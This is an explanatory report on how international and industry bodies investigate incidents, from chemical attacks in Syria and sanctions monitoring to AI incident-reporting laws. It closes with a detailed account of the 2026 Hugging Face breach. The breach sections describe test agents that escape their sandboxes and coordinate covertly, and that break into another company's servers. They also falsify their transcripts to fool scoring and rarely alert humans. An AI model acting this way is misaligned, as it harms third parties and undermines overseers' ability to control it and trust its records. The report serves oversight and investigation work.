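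The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required the organization's staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria on which the joint mechanism had not reported. The decision set no end date, so opponents had no renewal to block, but they could still challenge the new powers and their funding. That November, the conference voted 82 to 30 to reject a Russian and Chinese attempt to undercut the powers, The Moscow Times reported. Russia and Iran also forced the first budget vote in the OPCW's history and lost it 99 to 27, according to Gulf Times.

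The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It could not compel anyone to supply evidence, and President Bashar al-Assad's government would not let it into Syria. The team published its first report in April 2020, nearly two and a half years after the joint mechanism closed. It blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and a chlorine attack on Ltamenah in March 2017. In later reports it blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and ISIL for another mustard gas attack at Marea in 2015.

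The team's January 2026 report on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita (OPCW 2026) shows how the team worked without access. The attack injured 35 named people in October 2016, and the team took up the case more than seven years later. The fact-finding mission had obtained the gas cylinder in April 2017 and stored it on OPCW premises, so the team could still measure it and have laboratories test samples. The team also assessed 53 witness statements, studied satellite images, and had experts simulate more than 40,000 paths by which the cylinder could have reached its final position. It considered whether opposition forces had staged the attack by planting an old cylinder, and concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinder. "Reasonable grounds" is a common standard of proof in international fact-finding but is lower than a criminal court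 would require.

Assad fled Syria in December 2024. The new government let the team in and, in September 2025, gave it documents. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with any of the team's investigations. Security and logistical problems still kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished its investigation. Its experts advised that a visit after so long would probably have added little.

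In May 2026, OPCW inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, UN News reported. By October, Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents on Assad's programme, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). The munitions refute Assad's claim to have declared everything, which the joint mechanism's sarin finding had already contradicted in 2017, but they do not prove who carried out each attack.

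### The panel on North Korea and its replacement

The Security Council created a panel of experts in 2009 to monitor its sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes. The panel grew to eight experts, including nationals of Japan, South Korea and the Council's five permanent members. It reported twice a year and could ask any government for information. North Korea never cooperated, but other countries sometimes let the experts examine evidence. In April 2024, for example, panel members inspected missile debris in Kharkiv, Ukraine, and identified it as North Korean.

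On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen Security Council members voted for the renewal and China abstained. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and should be reviewed regularly. The panel's mandate expired on 30 April.

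In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The other ten members are all US allies or close partners. The team has no mandate from the UN Security Council, and no Chinese or Russian experts take part.

The team published its first report on 29 May 2025, thirteen months after the panel closed. It covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which a panel with a Russian member would have found very hard to discuss frankly. In 2018 the American ambassador had accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report that described Russian violations. The team's second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of the year. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rated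 this second report among the most comprehensive accounts of the subject, and noted that it drew on intelligence from private companies as well as governments.

MSMT published a third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), in September. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in breach of the sanctions, nearly all of them in China and Russia. The range is probably so wide because neither host government helps to count them. Before publishing, the team invited 35 countries to respond, and it printed replies that contained substantial new information. By contrast, states that comment on a draft air crash report have usually seen the evidence as well.

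Three single-theme reports in almost two years is less than the panel produced, but the reports have had practical effects. In October 2026 the eleven governments and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

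North Korea calls the team illegal, but it also rejects the UN sanctions, so its objection does the team little harm. Doubts among other governments matter more. Some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body the Council has mandated, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In a September 2026 statement, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), the eleven governments themselves urge the Council to restore the old panel at its former strength.

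### The walkout in eastern Ukraine

The Ukrainian and Russian general staffs set up the Joint Centre for Control and Coordination in September 2014, after the first ceasefire between Ukraine and Russian-backed separatists. Russia denied being a party to the fighting, so its officers acted as go-betweens with the separatist commanders. The centre worked alongside unarmed civilian monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that decides by consensus. The centre's officers passed on safety guarantees for the monitors' patrols and arranged local truces so that crews could repair water and power lines. They were also supposed to step in when fighters blocked the monitors.

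In December 2017 Russia announced that its officers would leave, and they left within days because no vote or notice period delayed them. Russia said Ukraine had restricted their movements and treated them disrespectfully. It also objected to a new rule requiring Russian visitors to supply personal data in advance. Ukraine suspected that Russia wanted to force it to deal directly with the separatists. Separatist representatives claimed places in the centre, but Ukraine refused to recognise them.

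The monitors could still patrol and count explosions. They recorded fewer ceasefire violations in 2018 than in 2017, so the walkout did not set off heavier fighting. But they no longer had a Russian officer with the authority to phone a separatist commander and get a patrol through. They now had to negotiate with the separatists directly, and separatist fighters often turned them back. The mission lasted until March 2022, when Russia refused to join the consensus needed to extend it.

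### The Nord Stream explosions

On 26 September 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which were built to carry Russian gas to Germany. The damage was in the economic zones of Denmark and Sweden. Germany, Denmark and Sweden discussed a formal joint investigation team, which would have bound them under European law to share what they found. Sweden declined, and its prosecutor, Mats Ljungqvist, said some of the Swedish evidence was secret for reasons directly tied to national security.

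The three countries investigated separately and exchanged information case by case. Russia, which partly owned the pipelines, asked to take part, and they refused. In March 2023 Russia asked the Security Council for an international inquiry. China and Brazil voted with Russia, and the other twelve members abstained, many saying that the national inquiries should finish first.

Sweden closed its Nord Stream case in February 2024 because it concluded that it lacked jurisdiction, and it passed material to the German investigators. Denmark closed its own case later that month after concluding that the explosions were deliberate sabotage but that it had insufficient grounds for a criminal case. German prosecutors later sought several Ukrainians they suspected of planting the explosives from a rented yacht. In autumn 2025 a Polish court refused to hand over one suspect, and Italy extradited another.

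The separate inquiries got quite far towards naming individuals, and a formal team might have got no further. But they produced no agreed account of the evidence, and Russia could dismiss every result as the work of its adversaries. Secrecy is in one respect a harder obstacle than hostility, because it can limit cooperation even between states that trust each other. Sweden trusted Germany and Denmark but still would not promise to share everything with them. Governments investigating an AI system that their own intelligence services use would have the same difficulty.

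### What the replacements recovered

Britain and its partners could rescue the Syrian investigation because the OPCW already had a treaty, laboratories, a budget and a voting rule that prevented any single state from blocking a decision. Syria also remained a member, and its duties continued after Assad's rule ended. The conference suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and the OPCW's Executive Council restored them in July 2026 after what it considered a significant change in circumstances, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The eleven countries monitoring North Korea had no such organization. They could pool what they already knew, but outsiders had no new duty to answer their questions.

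Most of the delay in the Syrian investigation came after the vote. The OPCW conference voted for a new team seven months after the joint mechanism closed, but the team took another year to start work and ten more months to report. The late start was tolerable because the cylinder from Kafr Zeita had been kept in storage. AI logs would need to be preserved in a similar way for an investigation to withstand such a delay.

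In both cases, access to the accused government changed less than one might expect. North Korea had never admitted the UN panel. Syria was obliged to admit the joint mechanism, which had an office in Damascus, but the mechanism's investigators never reached Khan Shaykhun. The greater loss was Russia's recognition of the investigating body. Russia had voted for both the joint mechanism and the panel, so it had to explain why it rejected their findings. It never accepted the replacements, so it can dismiss whatever they publish without contradicting itself.

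### The charge of partisanship

Russia objects to the OPCW team partly on legal grounds. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of its delegation argued that the treaty gave no OPCW body the power to assign blame, and that members would have had to amend the treaty to grant it. He also argued that blaming a state was part of the Security Council's exclusive power to coerce it. The majority relied on a treaty article that lets the conference review compliance. The team's narrow role supports the majority's reading, because the team establishes facts but cannot convict anyone or formally declare that a state has broken the treaty.

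The more common complaint is that the team serves the Western governments that campaigned for it. Its defenders point out that it has blamed ISIL as well as Syria, but this is limited evidence of fairness because no government defends ISIL. A finding against rebels whom Western states had supported would be stronger evidence, as the United Nations Command's findings against South Korea are. The team has made no such finding, though that may simply reflect who carried out the attacks it examined.

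The dispute over Douma has done more damage. Brendan Whelan, an OPCW inspector on the fact-finding mission there, objected that its inquiry had left out evidence against a chlorine attack. The OPCW censured him in 2020 for breaching confidentiality. In 2026 the International Labour Organization's tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse that decision and pay damages, as Whelan (2026) recounts. Brazil then told the OPCW's Executive Council that leaving toxicologists' opinions out of the final report may have weakened its conclusions. Maté's *As US and OPCW move on, Brazil puts Syria cover-up* quotes the statement and treats the omission as proof of a cover-up.

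The tribunal ruled on whether the OPCW had treated an employee properly, not on what killed people in Douma, so its ruling does not prove that those who deny the chemical attack are right. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) argues that abundant other evidence shows the attack was real. The Investigation and Identification Team also spent two years on the case before blaming the Syrian air force in 2023. Still, Brazil is hard to dismiss as an ally of Assad, and the OPCW would have been in a stronger position if it had published the dissenting opinions with its reasons for rejecting them, as the Dutch Safety Board did with Russia's objections over flight 17.

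The best answer to the charge is that the team asked Assad's government for evidence and got nothing concrete to support the government's denials. Outsiders can also check much of the team's published reasoning, though it redacts some names. The charge is stronger against the team monitoring North Korea. Its members impose sanctions on the country they monitor, as South Korea and its partners did when they investigated the sinking of the Cheonan. Much of the monitoring team's evidence is also government information that readers cannot examine. Security Council Report suggests that the team admit more countries and explain more about how it operates.

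## AI incident rules before July 2026: reporting without investigation

The OPCW's investigators had a mandate to establish who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, even while Syria's government kept them out. When the first serious incidents involving AI agents came in mid-2026, no American or European body could yet use comparable authority over AI companies. California and the European Union required companies to report some incidents, and six large companies had agreed to share safety information with each other. The United States had also created a board to investigate major computer security failures, but it had lost all its members in January 2025.

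### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
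- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about, meaning that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one of several listed ways.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

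These thresholds are high. If a thief copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it unless someone was hurt. If an agent broke into another company's servers and did a few million dollars of damage, its developer would probably have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may send a correction if it learns more, but does not have to.

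The Office of Emergency Services must review these reports, but the law gives it no power to demand logs, question staff or send investigators. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, by suing a developer with annual revenue above $500 million for up to $1 million per violation. A lawsuit would presumably let the Attorney General obtain documents through the court, but the state would first need grounds to think the company had broken the law. The law does not require developers to preserve logs after an incident, though it does require them to keep material they redact from their published safety documents for five years.

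Employees may be the state's best source of anything a company leaves out. Developers must not punish staff who work on these risks for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The public will learn much less, because the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without company names.

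New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so delaying a formal decision doesn't extend the deadline. Large developers must also give the office three named contacts for its questions.

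The new office will have no power to inspect a company either, but it may write rules requiring companies to provide more information after an incident. Such rules could bring New York closer than California to real investigation. The governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the Hugging Face breach.

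### The European Union

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The 2023 Chinese rule it describes requires companies to report illegal content, so it has little to do with accidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. These categories are much broader than California's. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, sets reporting deadlines of two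 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

European reports also have to explain more. The code's third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, called for the chain of events and a "root cause analysis" of the model's behaviour. At that stage the EU had not said how a company should do this analysis or what evidence to use. The company also investigates itself, so the investigation is still one-sided, though more detailed than what California asks for.

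The European Commission can go further than either American state. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, with help from independent experts and, if necessary, access to source code. But the act delayed these powers until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. They are also meant for checking compliance and studying large-scale risks, and the act creates no standing team to investigate accidents. The powers do have one advantage over most of the older arrangements, which is that a company can refuse to sign the code but can escape the act only by withdrawing its models from the European market.

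### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. The companies taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published that May, describes what they may exchange:

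- Flaws in models, such as ways of getting round their safeguards.
- Threats, such as details of people trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it.
- Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A company that receives this information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The list does not include publishing findings about another member or deciding who was responsible for an accident. These limits probably make companies more candid, since they are competitors who need to protect trade secrets and avoid antitrust violations. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples. Since the agreement is voluntary, a member could presumably stop contributing at any time.

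The May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to a government, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it, which the affected developer leads. The Forum warns that a duty to report does not give a government the ability to respond. It also argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report, and that short deadlines will produce unreliable reports if companies have to state the cause before they know it.

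The argument about candour has support from aviation, where Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements in court for much the same reason. But the Forum's members would have to report incidents themselves, so they benefit from narrow definitions. If near misses went mainly through voluntary channels, as the Forum wants, governments would hear about the most useful warnings only when a company chose to tell them.

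Independent investigation is not one of the three activities. The brief mentions outside specialists who help find the cause of an incident, but they work only as part of the developer's own response. They are not independent investigators who can reach and publish findings the company dislikes.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States had already tried something closer to an independent investigation of technology companies. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, according to the board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024). It was loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the EgyptAir crash. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the board had 20 members from government and the private sector.

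The board could not compel anyone to give it documents or testimony, but it completed three reviews. The first was on a software flaw in Log4j that affected systems worldwide, the second on the hacking group Lapsus$, and the third, the most important, on Microsoft.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the digital passes that let users into their accounts. The State Department noticed first, because it paid for a premium service that logged access to individual emails, which cheaper plans did not include. By the time the board finished its report in March 2024, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft but still did not know how or when the key was stolen.

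The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board interviewed 20 organizations, including other cloud companies, and found that some used protections Microsoft lacked. It recommended that cloud companies provide basic logs to every customer at no extra charge.

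The board also got Microsoft to correct its own account. In September 2023 the company had published an explanation of the likely cause. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it online until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. If Microsoft had investigated alone, the public might have been left with the wrong explanation for much longer.

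Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, says that Microsoft's chief executive responded to the board's report by telling all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Greene led the drafting of the order that created the board and later served on it, so he is not a neutral judge, but the report does seem to have had an unusual effect for an advisory document. The report depended on Microsoft's full cooperation, and Microsoft had an obvious reason to cooperate because the US government was both a victim of the intrusion and a customer. Greene thinks another company might refuse. He proposes giving the board a limited power to issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence), perhaps with approval from officials outside the board.

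He also describes a problem that subpoenas would not solve. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies respond to attacks, also managed the board. In late 2024 the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. Some of the companies worried that whatever they told CISA during the emergency would reach the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He thinks the board's staff should be outside CISA and that the board should wait until an attack is over before investigating it.

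### A board without members

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. In a memo quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, he said he was doing so to end the misuse of resources and put national security first. The dismissals stopped the board's Salt Typhoon investigation, which one dismissed member said had been at an early stage, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the year before, expected that any new members would have to start almost from scratch, even with the interview notes.

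The order that created the board remained in force. In February 2025 a senior official told senators that the department would bring the board back "at the right time". In May, four Democratic senators wrote a letter asking for this to happen immediately (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). By mid-September the administration had still appointed nobody, so the board, like the World Trade Organization's appeals body without its judges, had legal authority but no one to exercise it.

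The host government ended this investigation, whereas in the earlier cases a party usually stopped cooperating because it disliked the findings or the people making them. There is no sign that the board's findings prompted the government's decision, and the same memo also removed the members of a committee that advised the Coast Guard on navigation in the Great Lakes. When an investigation body exists at an executive's discretion, an ordinary change of government can therefore end its inquiry, even if every company involved is still cooperating.

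Creating a board by statute would help, because a president could not abolish it alone, but it might not have saved this investigation. According to a letter of 29 January 2025 published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), Congress had created and required some of the committees that lost their members. A law would also have to protect investigators' terms of office or let them finish open cases. The same weakness applied to the bills for AI boards later in 2026.

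### What researchers had asked for

Ezell and colleagues propose that AI incident reports include some of the evidence investigators need and that companies hold the rest. Every report would identify the exact version of the model and the tools it used, and could include a redacted log. The company would keep the complete log, with anonymised user identifiers, and a record of changes to each version of the model, and would share them with investigators on request.

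They also suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does risky work, such as handling someone's money, even if nothing has gone wrong. In serious cases, investigators could study the model on the company's premises or through a specially built connection, so the weights would not have to leave the company. None of this requires new technology, but Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that without regulation it would depend on companies volunteering, and they doubt that regulators would have the expertise to use the material well.

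Wei and Heim studied incident reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and identified seven choices that every designer of such a system has to make. Applying their list to California's law shows that the law provides for little action after a report arrives.

| Design choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly government awareness, with fines for not reporting |
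| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services; the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and security breaches that injure someone |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazards, risky situations, near misses or actual harm | Mostly actual harm; some deception by models |
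| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Developers' reports are exempt from public records requests |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Review, possible sharing within government and a yearly summary; no audit |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue learning and accountability together, because people report less freely to an agency that can fine them. They suggest running separate systems. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Reports from one group can also fill gaps in another's. In the agency's database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent that came from other sources.

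This would be harder to copy for AI, where the developer often has the only complete log. Wei and Heim also exclude security incidents from their study, although they accept that these can overlap with safety incidents. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, the break-in is both a safety and a security incident, and that company may be the first to notice.

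## The Hugging Face breach and the first outside AI investigations, July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and three inquiries followed. Hugging Face examined its own systems, and OpenAI examined its agents with help from the security company CrowdStrike. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, jointly ran the third inquiry.

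OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no open internet access. From 8 July, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they got into part of Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. The agents were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

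### Hugging Face investigates an unknown intruder

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, locked the agents out and rebuilt the affected machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but does not identify the model. The company thought someone might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight one. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face had to investigate alone because it did not know who the other party was.

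Hugging Face's investigators had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and used AI to reconstruct the sequence in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company.

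Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to an extract posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered them from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, so it could see part of the attacker's record as well as the damage on its servers. It was also the only party that could check its public models and software for tampering, and it found none.

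By the time the fuller timeline came out, Hugging Face knew that the agents were OpenAI's, but it had to infer why they had broken in because it could not see their instructions or written reasoning. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

### How the two companies matched their evidence

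OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its security staff to the ExploitGym agents. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face about the credentials.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account. These matches linked the two cases much more firmly than either company could have from its own records alone. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. KQED notes that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection.

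*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged to support a joint investigation. In its updated announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem. The two companies shared evidence, but each published its own account, and no joint body questioned staff from both or signed a single set of findings.

### What only OpenAI could find out

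OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. CrowdStrike, one of several outside experts assisting OpenAI's lawyers, helped validate the main findings. That gave OpenAI a second opinion, but CrowdStrike was working for the company under investigation.

The most damaging facts in the report concern warnings that OpenAI missed. In May, agents began leaving each other messages during training, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet use. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The managers handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI concedes that it could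 have acted sooner on some of these signals.

OpenAI could also search its training records for the origins of the behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. The company also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task had no legitimate way to succeed and seldom gave up.

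### The terms of the outside inquiry

METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was contracting with METR. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

OpenAI set the period under investigation to start on 26 June, when a model first gained administrator access to the service the agents used for messages, and to end on 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period of 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the material the investigators read was produced.

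The agreement allowed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only being tested?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

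OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could not look into the message boards of May or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

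The investigators could not run the main model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach, and said its own researchers had no access to it. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not retrieve it themselves.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except descriptions of the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. It allowed them to print only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. In return, METR could open the report with a statement telling readers whether important information was missing without explanation. In the published statement, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

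METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI commented on the investigators' drafts, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before both reports came out on the same day.

### Why the investigators went back twice

The original plan was for two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. When the investigators asked for more, it provided about 200 more transcripts and the full contents of the main message board. The message board data arrived late on the last day.

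OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators did not know how much they were missing. On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

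The company then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had found the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. The investigators repeated their test on another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely author of six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

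Few of the older investigators could measure what a party was holding back in this way. The neutral officers who watched the Cheonan inquiry knew their intelligence had been edited but not how much was missing. The test works here because investigators can use one set of records, the messages, to find gaps in another. It would be less useful if a company withheld both. The extra visits also changed the findings, since the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

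### What the outside investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent were copies of the internal model that OpenAI had locked away. Most, and possibly all, of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

The investigators' account of the motive differs from Hugging Face's. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring system to check how they had got the answer. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the check worked. OpenAI had never installed the check, so the agents could have passed the test by submitting the answers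 they already had.

To an investigator who could see only Hugging Face's servers, a search for clues about scoring would look much like a search for solutions. Telling them apart required the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held. OpenAI also describes the mistake about scoring, though it still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Written reasoning can be misleading, but here many agents' messages and actions fit the same explanation.

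Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical in their reasoning. They usually continued, often because other agents were taking part. A few held back. One vetoed a plan to email a real account owner because it amounted to social engineering, and the agent that had asked dropped the idea. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so.

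At least a fifth of the agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, an agent had falsified a command or result. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scoring system, not people. METR could not rule out subtler changes. An investigator who relies on an agent's log therefore has to check whether the agent could have altered it.

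Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspected that something outside the agents had ended their runs, but did not find out what.

### Using one of the models involved to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). Three people could not have read them in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, sorted the messages and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis.

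The investigators say these agents were often unreliable. While preparing one chart, an agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but this was slow because both the messages and the analysis were hard to understand. For some of the twelve searches they ran across all the transcripts, they did not have time to read much of the output.

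GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

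Copies of the same model had joined the attack and cooperated with other agents in work they recognised as forbidden. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but were not confident they would have caught one. They warned that reading about the agents' collusion might make the model more likely to collude.

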